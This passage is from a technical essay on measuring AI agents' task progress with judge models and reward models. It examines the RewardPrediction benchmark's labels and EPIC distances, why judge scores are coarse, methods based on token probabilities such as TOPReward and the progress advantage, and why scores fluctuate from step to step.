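Shen and colleagues also trained six reward models for the benchmark, starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained five on 35,000 pairs of attempts each, with one model per environment, and the sixth on all 175,000 pairs. Training rewarded each model for ranking the better attempt in a pair above the worse one.

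The five specialists averaged 0.287 in the environments they had trained on, which is better than either judge, but 0.600 in the other environments, which is worse than counting steps. The WebShop specialist, an extreme case, scored 0.242 on shopping but 0.706 or 0.707 in AlfWorld, BlocksWorld and TextWorld, so its output in those three had essentially no correlation with progress.

The paper reports a 138% increase in error, but the published distances imply a somewhat smaller one. Comparing the two overall averages gives 109%, and averaging the five specialists' individual increases gives 132%.

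The better judge, gpt-oss-20b, even beat two of the specialists in the environments they were trained on. In BlocksWorld its distance was 0.363, compared with 0.472 for the model trained there (lower is better). In TextWorld the distances were 0.115 and 0.203. The judge is more than ten times the size of the trained models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of prompting from the effect of size. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on the same pairs would be a fairer test.

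VLWM-critic did worst. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a small language model trained to judge how far a plan's predicted outcome is from a goal. It counts as a zero-shot method because it needs no training on the benchmark, even though it was trained to score progress. Its average of 0.738 is above 0.707, which means its scores tended to fall slightly as the labels rose.

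One possible reason is that this critic outputs a cost, which should fall as the agent approaches the goal. Comparing it with a progress score requires reversing its sign, which Shen and colleagues don't describe doing. A missing reversal wouldn't explain everything, though, because the distances imply negative correlations in AlfWorld and TextWorld but weak positive ones in the other three environments. The result is a poor guide to trained critics in general, and StateFactory's large reported advantage over this critic is less informative than its small advantage over a prompted judge.

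### How do the random attempts count?

A correlation needs variation in both sets of numbers. In a random attempt, the label is 0 at every step, so the formula for ρ divides by zero and the correlation is undefined. Shen and colleagues say they average the distance over all trajectories but don't explain how they handle those with constant labels, though their published numbers narrow down the possibilities.

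They can't simply have left out the random attempts. Counting steps gives nearly the same numbers as the labels on an expert's attempt, so its distance on the expert's potato attempt would be about 0.08, far below the reported average of 0.540. They also can't have counted each random attempt as uncorrelated, with a distance of 0.707. Random attempts make up half the benchmark, so no method could then average less than 0.354, yet the best trained model scored 0.178 in AlfWorld.

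The most likely explanation is that they put the steps of an expert's attempt and its random counterpart into one list and calculated a single correlation. This is an inference, but we can test it by working out what the step-counting rule would score on such a list.

Suppose both attempts are long, have the same length and contain no extra steps. Let x be the score from counting steps, which rises evenly from 0 to 1 in each attempt. The label y equals x in the expert's attempt and 0 in the random one. Then:

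- x has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12.
- y has a mean of 1/4, and y² has a mean of 1/6, so the variance of y is 1/6 − 1/16 = 5/48.
- xy also has a mean of 1/6, so the covariance of x and y is 1/6 − 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/24.

The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

ρ = (1/24) / √(1/12 × 5/48) = 1/√5 ≈ 0.45

This gives D ≈ 0.53. Short attempts give slightly higher values, such as 0.54 for seven steps, so pooling predicts the reported 0.540 well. Pooling all the attempts in an environment would give a similar number, so we can't distinguish the two versions using the published results.

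If this is right, the benchmark tests both whether a scorer can tell an expert from a random program and whether it can follow the expert's progress. The potato pair shows how much the first ability can affect the score. The table gives the distances that four simple scorers would get on the 14 pooled steps.

| Scorer | Scores on the expert's attempt | Scores on the random attempt | ρ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
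| Counts steps | 1/7, 2/7, … 1 | 1/7, 2/7, … 1 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Only recognises the expert | 1 at every step | 0 at every step | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Counts satisfied conditions | 0, 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1 | 0 at every step | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| Gives the illustrative scores from the earlier trace | 0.10, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70, 0.85, 1, 1 | 0 at every step | 0.996 | 0.04 |

The second scorer doesn't measure progress. It would score the task as complete when the expert has only just found the potato. Even so, its distance is 0.29, and for long attempts it would be 0.34. The average for gpt-oss-20b, 0.322, falls between these values, so it can't show on its own that the judge follows progress step by step.

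A real judge probably doesn't behave this way, since it can rarely identify an expert from the first action. Recognition alone also can't explain the TextWorld result, where gpt-oss-20b's average distance was 0.115. A scorer that only recognised the expert would get a worse distance, about 0.29, on a five-step attempt. It remains unclear whether recognition alone explains the results in the other four environments. Publishing the distances for expert attempts separately would largely settle this.

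Shen and colleagues describe the scores as "discrete and volatile". The third scorer uses only three values but still gets 0.21, well below the judge's AlfWorld average of 0.366. Coarse scores can therefore account for some of the judge's error, but perhaps not most of it. One pair isn't enough to settle this, and EPIC distance can't separate the sources of error because it combines coarse scores, jumps and plain mistakes into a single number. Shen and colleagues don't report how many distinct values their judges used or how often the scores changed when progress hadn't.

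### Are the labels right?

The third scorer made no mistakes about the kitchen. It loses accuracy because it counts milestones, while the expert's labels rise evenly with each step. This even rise can produce odd labels. In one attempt at the gluten-free meal task, the shopper opens a product's description and then clicks a button to return to the previous page. That click raises the label from 0.60 to 0.80, as much as choosing the product did. In another attempt, the shopper pages through search results for three steps, and the label rises by 0.14 or 0.15 each time.

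The zeros cause a different problem. In the random attempt at the meal task, the program happens to begin by searching for the text of the request, and the results include a packaged pasta for under $50. The expert's first search is similar and gets 0.20, but the random program's search gets 0. A judge that reads only the log up to that point has little basis for scoring the two searches differently, but giving them the same score lowers its accuracy.

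ScienceWorld seems to use a different kind of label. In the published example, an agent has to find a living thing and carry it to a yellow box. The label jumps from 0.17 to 0.67 when the agent focuses on a baby wolf, then stays at 0.75 while the agent carries the wolf through the kitchen and the hallway. These values look like the environment's own score for completed subgoals, although the paper describes labeling experts' steps by linear interpolation. A judge that raises its score steadily as the agent gets closer to the goal would do well in AlfWorld but badly in ScienceWorld, so the change in labels could explain some of the judge's higher error in ScienceWorld.

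Researchers who work with video of physical tasks have tried to build better labels. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) divides a task into meaningful stages and gives each stage a fixed share of the total. Progress rises evenly within a stage, falls while the person is making an error and rises again during recovery. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) gives each type of action a weight and removes the credit if a later action undoes the result. Its benchmark, LOOM, has 300 trajectories and 19,618 video frames with human-calibrated labels, and includes hesitation, setbacks and recoveries. Both methods still depend partly on elapsed time, because the first interpolates within stages and the second bases its weights on how long actions usually take. But unlike the linear labels for RewardPrediction's experts, both can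 record that an agent has gone backwards.

### Failures that look like successes

Random attempts are a weak test of whether a judge can recognise failure. In one, the ScienceWorld program tries to connect an orange to the outdoors, and in another, the TextWorld program examines a saucepan and eats a legume when it should be unlocking a safe. The benchmark has none of the less obvious failures typical of a language-model agent, such as heating a potato but leaving it on the wrong counter.

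It also leaves out the agent's own commentary, which can mislead a judge. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* argues that whether a judge is safe to use depends on whether it passes failed attempts. Overall agreement is the wrong measure because it counts rejecting a success and accepting a failure as equal errors, though their consequences differ. Correlation has the same problem because it treats scores that are too high and scores that are too low alike.

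The theory behind EPIC distance points to the same gap. Gleave and colleagues proved that if an agent learns the best behaviour for an estimated reward, its loss under the true reward is at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward and γ is the discount factor. K measures how well the test data cover the situations that the agents being compared would reach, and is at least 1. If one of these agents reaches situations that the test data don't include, no value of K works, so the guarantee no longer holds. An agent in training is likely to reach such situations, since it behaves neither like an expert nor like a random program.

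Even with perfect coverage, the guarantee rules out no loss at the distances in the table. With the potato pair's labels and a distance of 0.3, the formula allows a loss more than twice the greatest possible loss. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is "sound". A sound measure would guarantee that a small distance means a small loss compared with the gap between the best and worst behaviour. Gleave and colleagues' bound is still correct, but it depends on the size of the rewards, which can be large even when that gap is small. RewardPrediction can show that one scoring method agrees better with its labels than another, but one has to train an agent with a score to find out whether the score is good enough for training.

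### Results from other judges

Shen and colleagues used two judges, both from 2025 and small by the standards of December 2026. The abstract of the paper's ICML 2026 version gives the same main results as the March preprint, and no larger or newer judge appears to have a published score on RewardPrediction. It is therefore unknown how much of the error comes from weak judges.

The closest evidence comes from *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven open models from 2024 and 2025 in AlfWorld and ScienceWorld. Five of the seven have between 30 and 72 billion parameters. None had been trained to judge progress, and all reasoned before answering. In one test, a model saw two partial attempts at the same task and had to choose the one that had made more progress. In the other, it saw one partial attempt and a list of milestones and had to identify the milestone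 the agent had reached.

The labels in this study measure progress through the task, not elapsed time. For AlfWorld, a planning program works out how many steps remain from the current state, and progress is the share of the original plan that is no longer needed. An aimless step therefore doesn't raise the label, undoing earlier work lowers it, and a failed attempt is still scored on the progress it made. For an expert who follows the shortest plan, however, the label is again t/T. The ScienceWorld labels are the environment's own score.

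The models chose the more advanced attempt 92.5% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. They picked the right milestone 74.7% of the time, where guessing would give 15% to 20%. Larger models were more accurate up to a point. Averaged over both tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 67%, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored 90%, and the largest model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 88%.

The seven models averaged 94% on comparisons in ScienceWorld and 91% in AlfWorld, but gpt-oss-20b had its highest error on RewardPrediction in ScienceWorld. This suggests that judges can order ScienceWorld states well even when their scores fit the labels poorly. It doesn't prove that RewardPrediction's labels caused the high error, because the studies used different models and attempts.

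The comparisons were easier than scoring every step of an attempt. Zhao and colleagues left out AlfWorld pairs whose labels differed by 0.12 or less, because the planner's ordering is unreliable when two states are so close. In a chore that needs nine or more steps, a single step changes the label by less than 0.12, so the test excludes the small advances that a step-by-step reward has to detect. The milestone test also gave the models help that Shen and colleagues' judges didn't have, since the milestones had been generated with another prompt from a successful attempt at the same task. The models still picked the wrong milestone about a quarter of the time.

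## Why are the scores coarse, and can a finer signal be read from the model?

Shen and colleagues let their judges choose any whole number from 0 to 100, yet they describe the resulting scores as discrete. The scores are coarse partly because the program that collects them records only the number the model writes. Before writing it, the model computes a probability for everything it might write, and these probabilities can shift gradually as the agent advances. Most small shifts don't show up in the number. Several methods read the probabilities directly, which gives finer scores but not always more accurate ones.

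### How different assessments become the same number

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. At a temperature near zero, which Shen and colleagues used, the rule almost always picks the most likely token. The table shows invented probabilities for two steps of the potato task, assuming each score is a single token.

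| Step | Probability of 30 | Probability of 40 | Score written | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: take potato 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 30 | 31 |
| 3: go to microwave 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 30 | 34 |

The expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. At step 3 it is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 34. The walk to the microwave raises the expected score by three points but leaves the written score at 30. If the probability of 40 then rose from 0.49 to 0.51, the written score would rise by ten points. Writing only the most likely score can therefore hide or exaggerate a small change.

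Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, turn this into a short proof. Take any two scores, m and a. Let the model give a the probability ε and give m the rest. As long as ε is below one half, the model writes m. The expected score is

m + ε(a − m)

which is different for every value of ε. Two assessments can therefore produce the same written score and different expected scores.

The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Averaging also loses information. A judge that is certain of 35 has the same expected score as one split evenly between 30 and 40. If a judge can't tell whether the potato is hot, it might split its probability evenly between 40 and 70. The average of 55 is a reasonable guess, but it is wrong whether or not the potato is hot.

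The judge's reasoning can also be coarse. A judge that counts satisfied conditions in the potato task can only give 0, 50 or 100, and it may put almost all the probability on one score each time. Reading the probabilities then won't reveal small progress that the reasoning left out.

### Inflated scores and ties

Coarse scores are the biggest problem when they cluster in one part of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts, each with two chatbot responses, one of which GPT-4 had rated better. The judges scored each response separately from 1 to 10. The better responses often averaged above 8, but some judges also gave the worse ones an average between 7 and 8.

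Many pairs therefore tied. The table shows results for two of the judges, calculated from the paper's agreement rates with and without ties.

| Judge | Scale | Better response scored higher | Tie | Worse response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama3 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1 to 5 | 40.9% | 47.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1 to 10 | 49.9% | 30.9% | 19.2% |

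Asking the judge for a more precise number doesn't make its assessment more precise. Doubling the number of possible scores removed many ties but also created new mistakes. For Llama3 70B, ties fell by 15.4 percentage points, while correct orderings rose by 11.1 and wrong ones by 4.3. For Qwen3 14B, which was also one of Shen and colleagues' judges, correct orderings rose by 9.0 points and wrong ones by 7.2, only slightly better than breaking the ties at random.

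Progress scores may be less inflated than these ratings, because a chatbot response often looks good on its own, whereas a task to heat a potato is clearly unfinished if the log ends with the potato still cold.

Some model families use much more of the scale than others. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four judge models rate solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Half the solutions were wrong, but the two Qwen3 judges, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, scored most solutions near 10. The two gpt-oss judges, including the gpt-oss-20b that Shen and colleagues used, spread their scores across the range.

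Scores that cluster near the top of the scale can still rank solutions usefully. Son and colleagues called each judge 64 times per solution and averaged the scores. They then measured how well the averages separated correct solutions from wrong ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The larger Qwen3 judge scored 69.5 and gpt-oss-20b scored 69.0, but the Qwen3 judge separated the solutions by small differences near the top of the scale, many of which a single whole-number score would hide.

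The endpoints of the scale also affect how a model turns an assessment into a number. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Overall, the models agreed with the people best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. The raters could use fractions on all three scales, so this isn't evidence that coarse scores are better.

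In the same study, models were less consistent across scales on open-ended writing tasks than on tasks with clearer criteria. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's 3 out of 5 is equivalent to its 60 out of 100. This matters most when a program stops the agent at a fixed score.

### What coarseness costs on the potato pair

We can use the two potato attempts to compare the harm from coarse scores with the harm from undeserved credit. Suppose a judge awards one third of a point each for picking up the potato, heating it and putting it on the table. The expert's scores are then 0, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, and the random attempt gets 0 at every step.

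Let x be the judge's score and y the label at each of the 14 steps. The sums of squared deviations from the mean are 1.968 for x and 2.081 for y, and the sum of the products of the deviations is 1.992. The correlation is therefore

ρ = 1.992 / √(1.968 × 2.081) ≈ 0.98

This gives an EPIC distance of about 0.09, where 0 is perfect agreement. The table compares this judge with three others.

| Scores on the expert's attempt | Scores on the random attempt | ρ | D |
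|---|---|---|---|
| The labels, rounded to the nearest quarter | 0 at every step | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Thirds of a point for milestones | 0 at every step | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| The exact labels | 0.3 at every step | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Thirds of a point for milestones | 0.3 at every step | 0.88 | 0.25 |

Giving the random attempt an undeserved 0.3 lowers the correlation more than reducing the expert's scores to four values does. The two errors together lower it further, partly because the expert's first step now scores 0 while every step of the random attempt scores 0.3. The extra 0.3 lowers the correlation because the failed attempt gets it and the successful one doesn't. Adding 0.3 to every score in both attempts would leave the correlation unchanged.

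An undeserved 0.3 is a realistic assumption. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, with human ratings of answers to questions about images. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models scored the worst answers too high by an average of 0.89 to 1.98 points, or 22% to 50% of the scale. They also scored the best answers too low. Only one person had rated each answer, so some of the lowest ratings were probably mistakes, which would make the models look more generous to bad answers than they are.

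The comparison changes when the reward is the change in score from one step to the next. The labels rise by a sixth when the expert walks to the microwave and by another sixth when it heats the potato, but the milestone judge gives nothing for the first step and a third of a point for the second. If we start both attempts from 0 and apply the same formula to the changes instead of the scores, the milestone judge's distance rises from 0.09 to 0.45. The judge with exact expert scores still has a distance of 0.42 because of the undeserved 0.3, even though that error now counts only at the step where it first appears.

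Coarse scores are therefore a minor problem when a program compares attempts at very different stages, but a serious one when it has to reward individual steps. This calculation covers one pair of attempts, but the reason for the difference is general. A coarse score can stay close to the correct score throughout an attempt and still assign almost every gain to the wrong step.

### Averaging over the possible scores

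The most direct way to get a finer score is to calculate the expected score from the model's probabilities. The prompt ends where the score belongs. The program then reads the probability of each possible score, rescales them to add up to 1, and averages the scores using these probabilities as weights. Wang and colleagues have the judge model rate on a 100-point scale and convert the average back to the original five-point scale.

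The researchers tested this by having a judge score two chatbot responses separately and also compare them directly, then counting how often the scores conflicted with the comparison. With Llama-3.1-70B, using the expected score reduced conflicts from 23.3% of pairs to 14.9%. With GPT-4o, they fell from 28.0% to 22.6%. Even breaking ties at random would produce some of this improvement, because equal scores count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner.

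Wang and colleagues also tested the scores without counting ties, by using them to choose training examples for small models. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained on examples chosen with the finer scores won 24.2% of its comparisons in a standard test, compared with 20.9% for one trained on examples chosen with the judge's written scores from 1 to 5. The finer method used both a longer scale and averaging, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

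Girrbach and colleagues compared written and expected scores on a wider range of tests. In one set, a judge had to score the better of two responses higher, and the researchers broke ties at random. In the other, they measured the correlation between the judge's scores and ratings from people or GPT-4.

| Judge | Correct orderings, written score | Correct orderings, expected score | Correlation, written score | Correlation, expected score |
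|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.53 | 0.29 |

For the first three judges, the expected score improved the ordering but hardly changed the correlation. This may be because rounding has little effect on a correlation, as in the potato calculation. The reference ratings also came from five-point scales or averages of them, so they contained little extra detail for a finer score to match. If the pattern holds for agents, expected scores would help a search program choose between similar actions more than they would lower a judge's EPIC distance.

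Girrbach and colleagues attribute the failure of Qwen3 14B to poorly calibrated probabilities. Another possible cause, which they don't test, is that Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so 10 is a 1 followed by a 0. A program that reads only the first token would count every 10 as a 1 and rank the best responses at the bottom. In a separate test that used the judge's scores to rank 22 responses to the same prompt, Qwen3 14B's expected score had a correlation of −0.15 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.40 for its written score.

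Scores from 0 to 100 make this problem worse. With single-digit tokens, a first token of 7 could be the start of 7, 70 or 75. The program has to multiply the probability of 7 by the probability of each possible next token, including any that would end the number, and repeat this for every first digit with a meaningful probability.

A simpler option is to ask the model whether the response is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. With Qwen3 14B, this ordered 78% of pairs correctly, compared with 74% for its written scores. But for all four judges, the probability of "yes" correlated less well with the reference ratings than the written score did, because it was usually close to 0 or 1 and so was a poor measure of how good a response was.

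### Why reasoning makes the probabilities less useful

All these methods read the probabilities at one position in the text. If the judge has already written "the task is about 70% complete" in its reasoning, it will probably put almost all its probability on 70 when it reaches the score. Those probabilities then don't reflect its earlier uncertainty about which argument to write.

Kumar and colleagues measured how concentrated their three judges' score probabilities were. The most likely score had a probability above 0.99 in 26% of cases for LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained as a judge; 43% for a 15-billion-parameter Phi-4 model that reasons at length; and 83% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When one score has a probability of 0.99 on a scale from 1 to 5, the expected score can differ from it by at most 0.04. They didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning, so their results don't show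 how much reasoning contributed to the concentration.

The remaining probabilities are tiny, but they can still carry information. Kumar and colleagues trained a small predictor to turn the logarithms of the five probabilities into a range that should contain the human rating 90% of the time. Gemini had the most concentrated probabilities but also the narrowest ranges, though these still averaged 2.85 points out of a possible 4. The method leaves the judge unchanged, but it requires labels, since the predictor needed about 2,900 answers with human ratings.

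*TrustJudge* includes one comparison with a reasoning model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had conflicts in 58.8% of pairs, about twice as many as the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B (29.7%). Using expected scores reduced this to 49.3%, still far worse than the ordinary model without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics had damaged its ability to judge. One small model from early 2025 is weak evidence about current reasoning models, but the result shows that averaging can't make a poor judge reliable.

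We can also estimate the expected score by having the judge reason several times and averaging the scores it writes. This average includes the uncertainty about which argument the judge will produce, and the method works with a model that doesn't reveal its probabilities. Son and colleagues found that averaging could make even yes-or-no answers fine enough to rank solutions. They replaced their 1–10 scale with a yes-or-no question about whether a solution was correct, and averaged 64 answers from each gpt-oss judge. The new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.94 and 0.95.

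Eight calls per step may be enough, since for all four of their judges, the mean of eight scores differed from the mean of 64 by less than 5% of the scale on average. That would still require 400 calls for a 50-step attempt. The temperature also has to be higher than in Shen and colleagues' experiments, or the judge will produce nearly the same argument every time.

### Asking whether the task is done

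Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, avoid numerical scores altogether. They work with robots, so the judge is a vision-language model that watches a video of the attempt so far. The prompt states that the video shows the robot completing a given task, asks whether the statement is true, and ends just before the answer. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model's answer is "True":

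rₜ = log P("True" | video up to step t, instruction)

The model doesn't have to write anything, since the program needs only this one probability.

The logarithm matters because an unfinished task usually gets a very low probability. Suppose the probability of "True" rises from 0.001 to 0.01, then to 0.1 and 0.9. Most of the increase comes in the last step, but the logarithms (−6.9, −4.6, −2.3 and −0.1) rise almost evenly. The logarithm can therefore show early progress that changes the probability by only a few thousandths.

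To get a score from 0 to 1, Chen and colleagues subtract the lowest reward in the attempt and divide by the difference between the highest and the lowest. The four values above become 0, 0.34, 0.68 and 1. This step requires the complete attempt, so the scores can't guide an agent that is still working. Scores from different attempts also can't be compared, because a failed attempt in which the probability of "True" rose only from 0.0001 to 0.001 would still end with a score of 1. The unscaled reward has neither problem, but it doesn't naturally translate into a percentage of the task.

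The main comparison is with Generative Value Learning (GVL), a training-free method from 2024 that prompts the model to give its scores as numbers. The model receives the frames of a video in shuffled order and estimates how complete the task is in each one. Shuffling stops the model from simply giving later frames higher scores. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's scores and the true frame order, averaged over 33 sets of robot videos. A correlation of 1 means the scores always rise with time.

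| Model | GVL | TOPReward |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | −0.019 | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.218 | 0.874 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.572 | 0.430 |

The two open models contain much more information about progress than their written numbers show. With GVL, Molmo2-8B had a correlation of exactly 0.000 on most of the 33 sets. It may have given every frame the same number, the extreme case of a discrete signal, but the paper doesn't report the raw scores. Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to estimate robots' progress, reached 0.838 on the same videos.

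The advantage can easily disappear, as it did with Gemini. Google's interface puts every prompt into a chat template, a set of markers that formats text as a conversation. Chen and colleagues normally leave such templates out, but when they added one for the open models, the average correlation on three groups of their own robot videos fell from 0.945 to 0.500 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.652 to 0.523 for Molmo2-8B. The template may explain part of Gemini's weak result, but nobody outside Google can remove it to check.

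The comparison also favours TOPReward because it is given a video that gets longer at every step, whereas GVL's frames are shuffled. A model could infer something about the elapsed time from the length alone, and an estimate that simply rose with time would score a perfect 1 on this measure because all the videos show successful attempts.

Chen and colleagues addressed this by pairing finished videos with the wrong instructions. The average reward was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with the wrong one, which correspond to typical probabilities of "True" of about 19% and 0.6%. The score therefore depends on the task as well as on time. They also collected 150 successful and 129 failed attempts and scored each one by combining the rise in the score with a second yes/no question about the whole video. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a successful attempt outscored a failed one 94% of the time, about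 the same as with Robometer (93%). Both tests used complete attempts, so they don't show how well the score follows the intermediate steps.

To adapt the method to text, the program would simply replace the video with the log and read the model's probability that "put a hot potato in diningtable" is complete. This would need only one short pass through the model at each step, but the judge would have to answer without reasoning, which made Qwen3-14B less accurate in Shen and colleagues' experiments. The finer scores could easily be worse overall as a result.

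Fan and colleagues trained their AlfWorld agent with yes/no probabilities, which is some evidence that these can help text agents. However, their scorer was also given the outcome, which makes its task much easier than judging an unfinished attempt.

### Comparing two versions of the same model

Oh and colleagues read the probability of the agent's actions instead of the probability of a judge's answer. Most language models go through a stage of reinforcement learning late in their development. If the developer publishes the versions from before and after this stage, anyone can compare how likely each one is to take a given action. The paper calls the result the progress advantage:

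A(s, a) = β log [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)]

Here π is the later version, π₀ is the earlier one, *s* is everything the agent has seen so far and *a* is the action. The constant β describes how strongly training discouraged the model from moving away from its earlier version. Suppose training raised the probability of taking the potato to the microwave from 0.10 to 0.40 and lowered the probability of walking to the toaster from 0.10 to 0.02. With β set to 1, the first action scores log 4, or 1.39, and the second scores log 0.2, or −1.61.

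The formula follows from the goal of the training, which is to earn as much reward as possible while staying close to the earlier version. The best compromise between the two is

π(a | s) = π₀(a | s) exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β]

Q is the expected future reward after taking the action, and V is the value of the situation before choosing. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives Q − V, which is how much better the action is than that starting value. This holds even when the environment responds unpredictably, because Q averages over the possible responses.

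This value measures how much the training favoured an action rather than how much of the task is done, so adding up the values doesn't give a percentage of progress. It also reflects what the developer rewarded during training, which may have had little to do with the current task.

The method is training-free in the sense that it needs no labels or further training, but it relies on two existing versions of a model, one of them already trained with reinforcement learning. The user needs both versions and their token probabilities. The proof also assumes that the training reached its best possible result, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge is almost impossible to check for published models.

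The method also needs the right earlier version of the model for comparison. Developers rarely release the exact model from which reinforcement learning started, so the researchers often had to use an older one. To measure the effect, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and used the progress advantage to choose among 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. With the exact starting model as the reference, the method chose a successful attempt every time. With the older base model, it beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. Blending the older model's weights with those of the final model recovered about 60% of the difference.

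Unlike TOPReward, the method has been tested with text agents. Oh and colleagues had two small models from 2026 make eight attempts at each task in four benchmarks, which covered shopping, customer service and other tool use. They then used each scoring method to choose one attempt per task. The table shows the average success rates.

| How the attempt was chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
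| At random (average of the eight) | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| By the model's own certainty | 29.0% | 51.5% |
| By progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| Perfect choice | 45.4% | 67.5% |

Choosing the attempt in which the model was most certain of its words was worse than choosing at random, and an example in the paper suggests why. An agent correctly called a tool, but the later model gave the call a low probability, perhaps because such strings are rarer than ordinary sentences. The earlier model also gave it a low probability, so dividing one probability by the other removed most of the penalty.

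The gains varied a lot between tasks. In WebShop, progress advantage raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 26.4% to 42.0%. On a benchmark of multi-step tool calls, it reached 42.5%, the same as a single attempt in which the model always picked its most likely token. The researchers also chose the best way to combine token values for each task, which probably inflates the results. They report that a single fixed method still beat the alternatives.

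One of their tests compared the progress advantage with a prompted judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to write down its assessment. Each scored finished customer-service conversations by four different agents, and the researchers measured how often a successful conversation outscored a failed one. On airline tasks, the progress advantage did better for three of the four agents and almost the same for the other, with results from 0.72 to 0.87, compared with 0.52 to 0.73 for Sonnet. On retail tasks, Sonnet did clearly better for three agents, at 0.85 to 0.90 compared with 0.68 to 0.72, and about the same for the fourth. The retail comparison, which favors the written assessments, is more reliable because it uses 114 conversations per agent, while the airline comparison uses only 50.

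## Why do the scores jump from one step to the next?

A fine-grained score can still be erratic. Suppose a judge scores the expert's steps in the potato task and gives 30 when the agent picks up the potato, 20 when it reaches the microwave and 70 when the potato is hot. The drop to 20 is volatility, because the agent moved closer to its goal and lost no progress. Shen and colleagues attribute such jumps to "the probabilistic nature of generation", meaning that a language model picks each word at random from a range of likely ones. With the settings they used, this is unlikely to be the main cause.

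### What random decoding can explain

At temperature T, a model raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Shen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.01, so the power is 100. If the most likely word has a probability of 0.6 and the second has 0.4, the model picks the second less than once in a quadrillion tries. Even at 0.51 and 0.49, it picks the second about 2% of the time.

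At a low temperature, the judge gives nearly the same score each time it reads the same log. But each step of an attempt adds an action and an observation, so the judge never scores the same log twice during an attempt, and even a small change to the log can make the score jump. For example, one extra line about a closed microwave might change the first sentence of the judge's reasoning, and the rest of the reasoning builds on that sentence.

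This explanation is an inference. Shen and colleagues chose the low temperature to make their results reproducible, but they didn't publish repeated scores for the same log, so readers can't check how much randomness remained.

Some randomness can remain even at a temperature of zero, at least when a judge runs on a company's servers. *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a 2026 paper, measured how often two OpenAI models changed their verdicts when asked again. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform. The rate of changed verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable judge. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was about 5% overall but about 40% on the items where the verdict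 ever changed.

The suspected cause is the way servers process many users' requests together. The mix of requests can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and rounding then gives slightly different totals. This can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Ayyagari didn't test this explanation directly.

Random decoding adds noise to the scores, but a developer can mostly remove it. If it were the main source of inconsistency, raising the temperature should make judges much less consistent, but *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found little change across temperatures. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared judges' scores for agents' tool calls with the scores of a checking program. Agreement for a Qwen3-32B judge varied by at most 0.6 percentage points between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. These results are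 averages over many items, so they can hide changes in individual scores. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) found that the typical spread among five repeated scores for an item grew from 0.07 to 1.01 as the temperature rose, although the average of the five still ranked the items about equally well.

### Other reasons for a jump

A judge can also change how it interprets the goal, what it assumes about the environment, or what it means by a given score. The table lists a pattern to look for and a possible test for each source of variation.

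| Source | Pattern in the scores | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Random decoding | One log gets different scores on repeated calls | Score the same log many times |
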